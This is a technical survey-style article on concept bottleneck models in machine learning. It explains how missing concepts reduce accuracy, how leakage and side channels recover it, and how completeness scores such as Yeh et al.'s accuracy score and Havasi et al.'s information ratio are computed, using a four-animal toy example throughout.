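# Concept embedding models and bottlenecks with residual side channels

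## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of missing concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a list of human-readable properties of the input, called concepts, and then computes its answer from that list alone. For a photograph of a bird, one concept might be "has white wings". Every training example has a label for each concept. Users can see which concepts an answer is based on, and can change the answer by correcting one of them. But if the list lacks something the task needs, training on the remaining concepts can't supply it, and the model ends up less accurate than an ordinary network. Much of the work since 2020 has tried to recover that accuracy, either by giving each concept a learned vector instead of a single number (a concept embedding) or by adding unnamed dimensions alongside the concepts (a residual).

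### How the model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes the version that later work builds on. A concept encoder g maps an input x to k concept values, and a label predictor f maps those values to the answer. The model computes f(g(x)), so the input can influence the answer only through the concept values. Almost any network can be converted to this form by resizing one layer to k units and training each unit to match one concept.

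Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concept values lie from the labelled ones, and the task loss measures how far the answer lies from the right one. Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and, separately, fits the label predictor to the true concept values, so that the two halves meet only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the label predictor to the encoder's own predictions. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising

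task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ is a positive number that the builder picks. A very large λ makes joint training behave like sequential training, and a λ near zero leaves an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

Koh and colleagues tried all three regimes on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis from x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and joint space narrowing. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on this task, as the sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.418 grade points, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The second task was identifying bird species, where the independent model erred on 24.0% of test images, the sequential model on 24.3%, the joint model on 19.9% and the standard network on 17.5%. The choice of concepts probably contributed to the x-ray result, since radiologists use the same ten properties to assign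 the grade.

This constraint lets a user intervene at test time by replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one, after which the label predictor recomputes the answer. In the x-ray task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in groups, because a person who reports a wing's colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept at once. These interventions change only a value inside the model, so a concept doesn't have to cause the label for its correction to help. Correcting the model's value for swelling could make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate even if swelling predicts arthritis without causing it.

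The effect of such corrections depends on the training regime. In the x-ray task, the independent model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but better once all ten concepts were set to their true values, which makes sense because its label predictor was trained on true values.

### A toy task with one concept missing

Suppose a model has to sort photographs of animals into four equally likely classes. Two independent yes/no attributes, "striped" and "scaly", determine the class, and both are visible in every photograph. The list of concepts includes "striped" but not "scaly", which nobody has labelled.

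| Class | Striped (named) | Scaly (not named) |
|---|---|---|
| Garter snake | yes | yes |
| Zebra | yes | no |
| Crocodile | no | yes |
| Bear | no | no |

An ordinary network can reach 100% accuracy here, but a label predictor that receives only the true value of "striped" can reach at most 50%. A striped animal is equally likely to be a garter snake or a zebra, and an unstriped one is equally likely to be a crocodile or a bear. A user who intervenes to correct every mistake about stripes therefore raises the model's accuracy only to 50%.

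Information theory can measure how much information the concepts leave out. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average amount by which learning either A or B reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. In the toy task, picking one of four equally likely classes takes two bits. The photograph X provides both, so I(Y;X) = 2, where Y is the class. The concept "striped", written C, provides one, so I(Y;C) = 1. The conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C) is the information the photograph adds about the class once C is known, which here is the remaining 1 bit.

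*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses this last quantity to define the problem. A set of concepts is complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero and incomplete when it is clearly above zero. This makes completeness relative to a task. "Striped" alone would be a complete list for a model that only had to separate zebras from bears. Researchers can't read the quantity directly off a real dataset, as they can with a table of four rows, so they estimate it with completeness scores.

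### The two usual datasets

Most of the evidence about missing concepts comes from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 visual attributes marked on each image. Koh and colleagues cut the attributes to 112 and cleaned them by majority vote, so if more than half of the crow images are marked as having black wings, every crow image gets that label. As *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes, all training images of one species therefore share the same concept labels, and a property with several values, such as wing colour, becomes a group of separate yes/no concepts. The 112 concepts fall into 28 such groups.

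Each species in CUB has its own profile of 112 concept values, which identifies it, so the concept set is complete by construction. To study incompleteness, researchers remove concepts. The now common version, CUB-Incomplete, keeps 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it along with an animal dataset similarly reduced from 85 concepts to 9.

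Calling these concepts "complete" needs a qualification. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the majority-vote labels with the annotations of each individual image. The two agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, because sometimes a leg is hidden behind a branch, for example, or the male and female of a species look different. The best classifier they trained on the per-image annotations of the same 112 concepts identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. They treat this figure as a rough reference and not as a ceiling, because one crowd worker annotated each image and yes/no labels miss gradations that a network might detect. Still, it is far below the 70% or more commonly reported for concept models on CUB. A network can score well on the majority-vote concepts by recognising the species first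 and then filling in the labels that species was given.

The second dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of faces, each labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) uses it to build a task with a deliberately incomplete set of concepts. The task takes the eight attributes that divide the images most evenly and makes each combination of their values a class, which gives 2⁸ = 256 classes. Six of the eight attributes serve as concepts. The other two also help determine the class, but the model never gets labels for them.

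This is the toy task on a larger scale. If all eight attributes were independent and evenly split, perfect knowledge of six would still leave four classes to guess among, and accuracy could not exceed 25%. Real attributes are correlated, so the true limit is somewhat higher. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 24.2% for a bottleneck that rounds each concept to yes or no and 25.1% for one that passes on probabilities. Two designs with extra capacity beside or inside the concepts reached 30.2% and 30.6%. This version of CelebA uses a twelfth of the data and shrinks the images to 64 by 64 pixels, and even a plain network without concepts reached only 26.8%. Much of the difficulty comes from recognizing the attributes, and the missing concepts account for only part of the low scores.

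### What missing concepts cost

CUB allows a more gradual test, because an experimenter can remove concepts a few at a time and retrain. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this in 2022, drawing five random subsets of the 112 concepts for each subset size. Plain bottlenecks lost accuracy as the share of labelled concepts shrank, whether they rounded the concept probabilities or passed them on unrounded. The accuracy of the models with extra capacity hardly changed. The concept embedding model reached 77.1% with all 112 concepts and 76.8% with 28.

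Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 curves compare ways of training a single architecture, which represents each concept as one number between 0 and 1, as the number of concepts varies. A short concept list hurts the performance of independently trained models more than that of models whose training lets extra information into the concept values. On the 22-concept task, an independently trained model reached 47.6%, while a model with 500 unnamed dimensions beside the same 22 concepts, and an extra training term that rewards right answers when the concepts are correct, reached 73.3%.

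A gap of almost 26 points is large, but it comes from deleting concepts at random. In principle, eight well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to tell 200 species apart, since 2⁸ = 256. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) comes surprisingly close to that. It ranks the concepts so that informative and non-redundant ones come first, and a sequentially trained model with the top 16 scored 72.1%, against 73.8% with all 112. So the number of missing concepts matters less than which ones they are. This is of limited help to someone building a model for a new task, who would need something like the complete list to pick the best 16.

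The audit by Saralajew and colleagues also affects how to read these curves. Because the labels describe the species rather than the individual picture, the curves show what happens when columns are removed from a table of species profiles. They are decent evidence of how much performance is lost, in relative terms, with a shorter list, but poor evidence of how well a model could name a bird from 22 or 112 properties visible in the photograph.

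### Why blocking leakage makes the loss worse

The difference between the training regimes is leakage, which is information in a concept's representation, or beside it, that the concept's label does not account for. This information can be about another concept or about the task. In the notation above, task leakage means I(Ĉ;Y) is greater than I(C;Y), where Ĉ is the value the model computes for a concept and C is the true label.

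The toy task shows how this can happen inside a single number. Imagine a jointly trained model that outputs the following values for "striped":

- 0.95 for garter snakes
- 0.65 for zebras
- 0.35 for crocodiles
- 0.05 for bears

All four values are correct when rounded at 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the values are all different, and a label predictor can learn which range belongs to which animal. Task accuracy is then also 100%, even though the model supposedly uses only stripes. The value carries two bits about the class, one more than the label "striped", and the extra bit encodes "scaly". Joint training pushes towards such codes because the task loss also updates the encoder, which favours any value that helps predict the class.

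Independent training removes the reward for leaking extra information through the concept values. The label predictor trains only on ones and zeros, and for a one the right answer is "zebra" half the time and "garter snake" the other half. It therefore never learns to treat 0.95 differently from 0.65, and its accuracy stays at 50%. Rounding the concept values before they reach the label predictor has the same effect in this example. These measures reduce accuracy little when the concept list is complete, because the concepts already contain nearly all the information needed to predict the label. If the list is incomplete, they block the only route by which the missing information could reach the label predictor.

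This kind of leakage makes concept values hard to interpret and correct. A user who reads "striped: 0.65" would take it for mild doubt about stripes and could not guess that it means "no scales". A user who corrects a zebra's value to 1 pushes it into the range for garter snakes. Researchers disagree about how much of this harm is unavoidable, and Espinosa Zarlenga holds that some leakage is necessary and can be made harmless.

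### What a builder can do

The simplest remedy is to label more concepts. In the toy task, adding "scaly" to the list solves the problem completely. On real data, this is expensive because someone has to annotate every training example again, and it assumes that the builder can work out what is missing. Automatic pipelines that draw concepts from large pretrained models reduce the cost, but Espinosa Zarlenga reads their published results as showing that the resulting models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. The CUB audit also suggests that labels of doubtful quality may lengthen the list without adding much that a person could verify in the picture.

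A builder can also accept the lower accuracy. The model then works the way it appears to, which for some uses may justify losing several points of accuracy. A loss of 26 points, or of half of all cases as in the four-animal example, is harder to defend.

The remaining option is to give the label predictor information beyond the named concepts' values. Any route for this information is a side channel, and *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) groups the many designs that have one, including concept embeddings, into a single family. Koh and colleagues raised the possibility of a direct connection from the input to the answer in 2020, but noted that it may also carry information about the named concepts, which would prevent anyone from cleanly correcting a single concept. In the toy task, adding one unnamed dimension that carries only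 "scaly" raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and the label predictor still relies on "striped" for its half of the decision. If the side channel carries the whole class instead, accuracy is also 100%, but the label predictor can ignore "striped".

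## Measuring whether a set of concepts is complete

Before adding a side channel, a builder needs to know how much the named concepts leave out. Task accuracy alone can't show this, because a concept model can also do badly when its concept encoder predicts the wrong concepts from the photographs or its label predictor is too simple. Researchers mostly use either an accuracy score, which measures how much of a full model's accuracy the concepts can recover, or an information score, which measures how much of the available information about the label the concepts contain. The two scores differ even for the four animals in the toy task, and both are easy to inflate.

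### Recovering a model's accuracy from its concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, defined the accuracy score for networks already trained without concepts. They split such a network f into Φ, which turns the input into activations at an intermediate layer, and h, which turns those activations into a prediction. A concept is a direction in activation space. Its score for an input is the inner product of the activations with that direction, which is large when the input lies close to the concept. For images, they compute a score for each patch and set scores below a threshold to zero, because a low score only means that the concept is absent. They then rescale each patch's scores to unit length and join them into one list, v(x).

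The next step tests whether h can still do its job when it receives nothing but v(x). The list has the wrong shape for h, so a learned map g first translates it back into activations. The completeness score, written η, is

η = (accuracy of h(g(v(x))) with the best g − a) / (accuracy of f(x) − a),

where a is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they support the same accuracy as the full network. In the experiments, g is a small network with 500 hidden units. Gradient descent fits it while h stays fixed. Training a new network from v(x) to the label would also work, but keeping h ties the score to the model under study and leaves far fewer parameters to fit.

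In a concept bottleneck model, g can predict the label directly from the concept values, without translating them back into activations. In the toy task, the full network reaches 100% accuracy, guessing reaches 25%, and predicting from perfect knowledge of "striped" reaches 50%. The score is therefore (50 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 1/3.

Yeh and colleagues score concepts as a set because a concept that is useless alone can be decisive when combined with others. Their example is a model that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of several independent coin flips, which tells you whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows all but one of the flips can still only guess the output, so that set has a completeness of 0. Adding the last flip raises it to 1.

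### Searching for complete concepts

The same formula can guide a search for concepts that nobody has named yet. Yeh and colleagues train the concept directions and g together to maximise

average log-probability of the right label, given v(x) + R,

where R keeps the concepts readable. One part of R increases as each concept moves closer to the patches that most resemble it, so that those patches are likely to show the same thing. Another part penalises concepts for pointing in similar directions.

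The first test used artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Twenty graduate students looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and picked the shape those patches shared, with eight students judging each method. The completeness-based search recovered all five shapes, while the best of the four alternatives recovered 3.9 on average. This test favours the method because the images were built to contain a small, complete set of concepts.

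On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the search began with 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. These concepts had a higher completeness score than those from every other method, and a much higher score than those from a version trained without the completeness term. On film reviews, four concepts were enough for a score of 0.97 against a network with 90% accuracy. However, the network only had to decide whether a review was positive or negative, and concepts that nearly restate the label will always look complete. The phrases closest to one of the four concepts are full of words like "worst" and "awful", and those closest to another contain "excellent" and "perfect".

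### Dividing the score among the concepts

A score for the whole set does not show which concepts matter. ConceptSHAP, also from Yeh and colleagues, divides it up by Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. Each concept's share is the average rise in completeness when that concept joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join. For m concepts, the share of concept i is

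sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts and |S| is the size of S.

Suppose the toy model now has concepts for both attributes, "striped" and "scaly". The score is 0 with no concepts, 1/3 with either concept alone and 1 with both. Adding "striped" first raises the score by 1/3, and adding it second raises the score by 2/3. Its Shapley share is the average, 1/2, and "scaly" gets 1/2 in the same way. Shapley shares add up to the total score, are equal for interchangeable concepts and are zero for a concept that never changes the score.

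A share is easy to misread, though. In the XOR example with two flips, each flip also gets 1/2, although neither is useful alone. Redundant concepts cause the opposite problem. If the toy list contained "striped" and an exact duplicate called "banded", each would get only 1/6, and a builder who dropped both as unimportant would lose everything the list contributed.

On the film reviews, the four shares are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. They add up to about 0.90 rather than the 0.97 the definition requires, possibly because Yeh and colleagues estimated them by regression. It is a little surprising that the second concept has a larger share than the first, because adding phrases typical of the first concept to the reviews lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suspect that the second concept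 captures mildly negative reviews that the first one misses. If so, a concept's share reflects how much it adds to the other concepts rather than how strongly it moves a single prediction.

The score can also be computed for each class, which can show where the missing information matters. With only "striped" named, the best map has to assign all striped photographs to one animal and all the rest to another. If it assigns them to zebra and bear, those two classes score 1, while garter snake and crocodile score (0 − 25) / (100 − 25) = −1/3. The four scores average to 1/3, the overall score. But assigning the photographs to the two reptiles would have been equally accurate and would have reversed the scores. In this case, the scores show which classes the concepts fail to separate, but not which one is harder to recognise.

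### A formula for one concept and one yes/no answer

Fitting g takes time, and nobody can be certain of having found the best one. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, showed that counting is enough when there is a single yes/no concept c and the model h gives a yes/no prediction. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the best achievable accuracy is

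1/2 + 1/2 × ( |E[h | c = +1]| × P(c = +1) + |E[h | c = −1]| × P(c = −1) ).

The term E[h | c = +1] is the average prediction among inputs that have the concept. It is close to +1 or −1 when nearly all of these inputs get the same prediction, and 0 when the predictions split evenly. The best g outputs the more common prediction for each value of c.

In the toy task, suppose a model predicts only whether the animal is a zebra. Its predictions split evenly among striped animals, so the average is 0. It always predicts no for unstriped animals, so the average is −1. The formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 × (0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 0.75.

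The choice of baseline matters here because always answering "no" is also right 75% of the time. If the baseline *a* in the completeness score is the accuracy of a coin toss, "striped" scores (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 1/2. If *a* is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, "striped" scores 0. Yeh and colleagues define *a* as the accuracy of random prediction, which could mean either. The two baselines are equal when classes are the same size, but with rare diseases or rare birds the choice between them could change the conclusion.

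Feng and colleagues also use the formula to explain that completeness measures a concept's importance by whether it is sufficient for a prediction. An older method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class's output is to a concept, which is closer to testing whether the concept is necessary. For example, stripes are necessary for a zebra but not sufficient, since garter snakes have them too.

### The share of information in the concepts

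Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, objected that an accuracy-based score can be perfect even though the concepts have lost information about the label. They proposed the ratio

C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x),

where y is the label, c the concepts and x the input. The numerator is the information the concepts provide about the label, and the denominator is the information that concepts and input provide together. The difference between the two is I(y;x|c), the same quantity that defines incompleteness in the first place. So C equals 1 exactly when the input adds nothing once the concepts are known, and 0 when the concepts contain no information about the label.

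On real data, estimating C requires a trained model with a side channel. In the model of Havasi and colleagues, this consists of extra yes/no dimensions z that nobody has named, and the label predictor uses both c and z. They then train a second, very small network, q(z|c), to guess z from the concepts alone. Averaging the label predictor's output over those guesses gives a prediction that uses only the concepts. The estimate is

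C ≈ (H(y) + average log-probability of the right label with z guessed from c) / (H(y) + average log-probability of the right label with z computed from x),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has seen anything.

In the toy task, H(y) is 2 bits and z can learn to represent "scaly". When z is computed from the photograph, the model gives the right animal a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the denominator is 2. When q predicts z from "striped", it can only give each value of z a probability of 1/2, so the right animal also gets 1/2. The base-2 logarithm of 1/2 is −1, so the numerator is 1 and C is 0.5.

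| Concepts named | Best accuracy | Accuracy score | Information | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| Striped | 50% | 1/3 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Striped and scaly | 100% | 1 | 2 bits | 1 |

With imperfect networks, the numerator and denominator both tend to be too low, so their ratio can err in either direction. A badly trained side channel makes the concepts look more complete than they are.

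Havasi and colleagues tested C by training models on growing subsets of concepts. The tasks were predicting a hospital warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever", and identifying birds on CUB. In both, C rose towards 1 as they added groups of concepts. On CUB, it reached 1 before accuracy with the true concept labels had peaked. They attribute this to concepts that aren't visible in the picture. For example, if the photograph hides the bird's belly, a label for belly colour can improve accuracy by supplying information that the model couldn't have got from the image. A user who knows the bird could therefore still add useful information when C is 1.

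### Why the two scores disagree

In the toy task, naming "striped" raises the best accuracy from 25% to 50%, and then naming "scaly" raises it to 100%. Each attribute provides one bit of information, which doubles the accuracy. In percentage points, however, an attribute adds 25 if it is named first and 50 if it is named second.

The gap between the two scores widens as the number of attributes grows. In the idealised CelebA task, with six of eight independent and evenly split attributes named, the information score is 6/8 = 0.75. The best possible accuracy is 25% and chance is 1 in 256, so the accuracy score is about 0.25. Both scores are correct, because the named attributes carry three quarters of the information about the class but are enough to pick the right class only a quarter of the time.

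The scores can also disagree in the other direction, as Havasi and colleagues pointed out. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and half test positive for it. Of those who test positive, 70% have the disease, compared with 30% of those who test negative. An x-ray then splits the positive group into two equal halves with risks of 55% and 85%, and the negative group into two equal halves with risks of 15% and 45%. The best guess for each patient is the same with or without the x-ray, so accuracy is 70% either way and the test's accuracy score is 1. Its information score is only about 0.6. A doctor deciding whether to operate would care about the difference between 55% and 85%, so would probably want the information score. If only the best guess matters, the accuracy score is the more direct measure.

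### What can distort a score

The score depends heavily on how flexible g is. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* gives an example with two yes/no concepts and a label that is their XOR. The concepts fully determine the label, but a linear predictor can get at most three of the four combinations right. If all four are equally likely, the accuracy score is at most (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5 when it should be 1. Fitting several kinds of predictor and keeping the best is an easy precaution. Saralajew and colleagues did this when testing the per-image bird annotations, comparing logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees. The neural network gave the 37.5% accuracy that they report.

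A flexible g causes the opposite problem when its inputs are a model's own concept values. The leaky toy model gave each of the four animals a different value for "striped", so g can identify every animal from these values, and completeness is 1 even though the list is missing a concept. With true labels, or values rounded to yes or no, the score returns to 1/3. Havasi and colleagues avoid this problem because their label predictor accepts only yes/no concepts.

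This kind of leakage doesn't require training the encoder on the task. Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders on CUB's concept labels alone, then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting concept scores. The classifier identified 72% of the birds correctly with an ordinary encoder, but only 43% with an encoder that computes each score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Both encoders used the same 112 concepts, so a completeness score computed from predicted concepts partly measures the encoder.

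The choice of labels matters just as much. Using the 82.5% accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported for a standard network, we can estimate the completeness of the per-image annotations of those 112 concepts as (37.5 − 0.5) / (82.5 − 0.5) = 0.45. The majority-vote labels identify every species, so they would score about 1.2. These figures are rough because they combine results from different papers, but they show that the accuracy score can exceed 1. This happens whenever the concept labels contain information that the full model failed to get from the picture.

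A final ambiguity is whether the concepts should predict the true labels or the model's own outputs. Yeh and colleagues describe completeness as a way to explain a model's predictions, but their formula measures agreement with the true labels. If the full network and the concept-based version are each right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different ones, the score is 1 even though they agree on only 80% of inputs. Feng and colleagues use the model's outputs instead. They argue that someone asking how an applicant's profession affects a loan decision doesn't need to know whether the applicant later repaid. Their choice makes sense for explaining an existing model, but someone building a new one should use the true labels.

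### Random directions as a control

A set of concepts can have high completeness even if its members mean nothing. Suppose that a network's activations for the toy task are two numbers, one for stripes and one for scales, each 0 or 1. An arbitrary direction such as 0.8 × stripes + 0.6 × scales gives 1.4 for garter snakes, 0.8 for zebras, 0.6 for crocodiles and 0 for bears. The four values differ, so a flexible g can recover every animal from this one number. The direction therefore has a completeness of 1, compared with 1/3 for "striped", even though it has no sensible name. This calculation gives g the number without thresholding or rescaling it, as does the version of the formula in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022).

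The same thing happens on real images. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports that a bottleneck with 64 random concepts reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With more random concepts, it approached the accuracy of a classifier without a bottleneck. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares random directions with learned concepts in bottlenecks added to an already trained network. For the same number of dimensions, learned concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy.

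*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) uses linear algebra to explain an important part of why models can score well with irrelevant concepts. Many recent models multiply an image's features by one matrix to get concept values, then multiply those values by a second matrix to get the label. The two multiplications are equivalent to one, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier, and with enough concepts their content makes no difference. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class image dataset with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts. With a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. This is a clear improvement, but accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

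These results make a high completeness score hard to interpret without a comparison. The obvious control is to draw the same number of random directions, fit the same kind of g to them and report how much higher the named concepts score. Older scores would benefit from this control too. For example, *CEBaB* (2022), which studies language models on restaurant reviews, reports a completeness above 0.9 for four concept directions (food, service, ambiance and noise), but a reader can't tell from that number how well four random directions would have scored.

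Human labels need a different control from random directions, because the problem can lie in how the labels were made. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tests VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label concepts and checks each training image only for the concepts assigned to its class. After the researchers replaced every concept name with random text, the model could still make correct predictions from one or two of these concepts, because the labels revealed the class. CUB's majority-vote labels have a similar weakness. If each of the 200 species had 112 random yes/no labels, every species would almost certainly have a different set, and the meaningless list would be as complete as the real one.

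### Measures from 2026

Recent work tends to replace the single score with more specific measures. Tapli and colleagues measure whether concepts are relevant before training a model. They use a vision-language model, which places images and text in a common space, to rate how similar each image is to each concept's name. They then convert the 100 highest ratings into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The maximum entropy for 100 concepts is about 4.61.

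| Concept set | ImageNet100 (objects) | CUB (birds) | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the dataset | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

Relevant concepts have the lowest entropy on all three datasets, but on CUB the margin over Roman law is small. A relevant set of concepts can still be incomplete. In the toy task, "striped" is highly relevant but leaves out half the information. The measure is therefore better suited to rejecting a bad list than to showing that a good one is complete. Tapli and colleagues warn that no single cut-off works for every vision-language model.

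Other measures concern how many concepts a model needs. *AnyBottle* (2026) counts the concepts required to reach 90%, 95% and 98% of the accuracy a model has with its full list, and separately reports the accuracy gap to an unrestricted "teacher" network. *ReCBM* (2026) calls a subset of concepts sufficient if the model can use it to match both the task accuracy and the concept predictions it achieves with the full list. Both comparisons with the full list are useful for shortening it, but they can't show what it lacks. If the toy model's concepts were "striped" and "banded", then "striped" would be sufficient by ReCBM's standard, but the model's accuracy would still be 50%. The gap to the teacher would reveal this problem.

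### Acting on a low score

There is no agreed threshold for a low score. Yeh and colleagues usually aimed for more than 0.95 when tuning their search, but they could invent concepts until they reached that score. A builder with a fixed list of concepts should first try a more flexible g. If the score rises a lot, the concepts were adequate and the label predictor was too simple.

A low completeness score can also result from how the concepts were chosen. *GCExplainer* (2021) looks for concepts in neural networks that classify graphs or the nodes within them, and reports scores from 0.678 to 1.000 on seven datasets. The lowest score was for a network with 99% accuracy. A large background structure dominated the concepts found, crowding out the small structures that defined most of the classes. It would be reasonable to search again with more balanced examples.

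If the score is high but the concept model is inaccurate, the list is probably not the problem. Havasi and colleagues found this on CUB with all 112 concepts, where C was 1. Their yes/no bottleneck reached 79.5% accuracy, and letting the encoder use its earlier concept predictions when making the next one raised this to 81.7%. The right fix was therefore to change the encoder rather than to lengthen the list or add a side channel.

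When the score stays low after these checks, the model needs information that its concepts don't contain. Labelling more concepts is the cleanest way to supply it. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete lists are normal in practice, and that people are unlikely to give up much accuracy for interpretability. On that view, the label predictor needs some way to use other information from the input. Havasi and colleagues likewise treat a low C as a sign that the model needs a side channel, and suggest inspecting the channel's unnamed dimensions for concepts to add to the list.

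But C can't show whether a model with a side channel still uses its named concepts. Suppose that z in the toy task encodes the whole animal instead of just "scaly", and that the label predictor doesn't use "striped". Guessing z from "striped" still leaves two equally likely animals, so C is 0.5, as before. Measuring how much the model depends on its side channel requires a different test, such as the Sidechannel Independence Score.

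## Adding unnamed dimensions beside the concepts

The most direct way to compensate for missing concepts is to compute extra values from the input and let the label predictor use them alongside the named concepts. Since 2021, researchers have tried unlabelled neurons, the scores of a second predictor, and signals that determine which logic rule the model applies. Most of these designs recover much of the lost accuracy, but they differ in how much of the decision a user can still understand.

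### A common scheme

In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, David Debot and Giuseppe Marra describe all these designs as versions of one model with three parts. A concept encoder computes the concepts c from the input x, a side-channel predictor computes the extra information z from the same input, and a label predictor uses both. The probability of a label y is

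p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c,z),

where the sum runs over every combination of c and z.

Suppose the model in the toy task sees a zebra and gives "striped" a probability of 0.9. Its side channel is one yes/no dimension that has learned to represent "scaly", with a probability of 0.2. The probability of "zebra" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while garter snake gets 0.18, bear 0.08 and crocodile 0.02. If a user sets "striped" to 1, zebra rises to 0.8 and garter snake to 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is about scales, and the user can't see or correct it because the dimension has no name. Many designs output a single value for each concept and extra dimension instead of probabilities, so the sum over their possible values reduces to one run of the label predictor.

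Debot and Marra also distinguish two ways in which such a model can be interpretable. It is functionally interpretable if the label predictor is simple enough to read, such as a linear layer or a short logic rule. It is representation interpretable if everything the label predictor uses has a known meaning. A linear layer that puts all its weight on one unnamed neuron is functionally interpretable, but a reader learns nothing from it about why the model chose the label. Most of the designs below are meant to be functionally interpretable, but their side channels remain unnamed.

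### Extra neurons in the bottleneck

The simplest design widens the bottleneck by adding neurons without concept labels alongside the labeled ones. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this design, a hybrid CBM, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. The concept loss applies only to the labeled neurons, while the task loss trains the whole network. The extra neurons need joint training because there are no labels to train them on beforehand.

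Mahinpei and colleagues used an artificial dataset with three independent yes/no concepts, each true half the time. The task was to tell whether at least two were true. They labelled two of the concepts and added one neuron that could learn the third. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true values of the two labelled concepts had an AUC of 0.875. But a jointly trained bottleneck with only the two named neurons reached 0.999, because information about the third concept leaked into their values. This left almost no room for the extra neuron to improve the result, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy such a neuron recovers.

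The unnamed neuron predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, and in some runs it also contained information about the named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that the neuron does not consistently align with the missing concept. However, nothing in training determines the neuron's sign, and an AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1 because it means the ranking is exactly reversed. The wide spread is therefore compatible with the neuron learning the concept in some runs and its opposite in others.

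The extra neuron also seems to have reduced leakage. When it was added, the AUCs with which the two named neurons predicted the missing concept fell from 0.75 and 0.74 to 0.68 and 0.69, not far above the 0.64 and 0.66 in a model with labels for all three concepts.

Real images provide better evidence on accuracy. The model that gained almost 26 points on CUB-Incomplete was a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed dimensions, although its extra training term may account for some of the gain. In these models, a user can read the named concept values, but the label predictor is usually a neural network, so the user can't read how it combines those values with the unnamed dimensions.

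### Weights that change with the image

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, also add unnamed dimensions but use a weighted sum as the label predictor:

score(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + …

The sum includes named and unnamed concepts, and a second network computes the weights θ(x) separately for each image. A user can therefore see how much each concept added to a particular prediction. The idea comes from self-explaining neural networks, an earlier design that learns all its concepts without labels.

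Training adds two terms to the task loss and the concept loss. The first uses a small network, the discriminator, that receives concept values and image features and learns to classify whether both came from the same image. It can do this only if the concept values contain information specific to the image. The second term keeps the weights steady, so that the model behaves like an ordinary weighted sum when the image features change slightly. The original self-explaining networks reconstructed the whole image instead of using a discriminator, but reconstruction required too much computation for Sawada and Nakamura's photographs.

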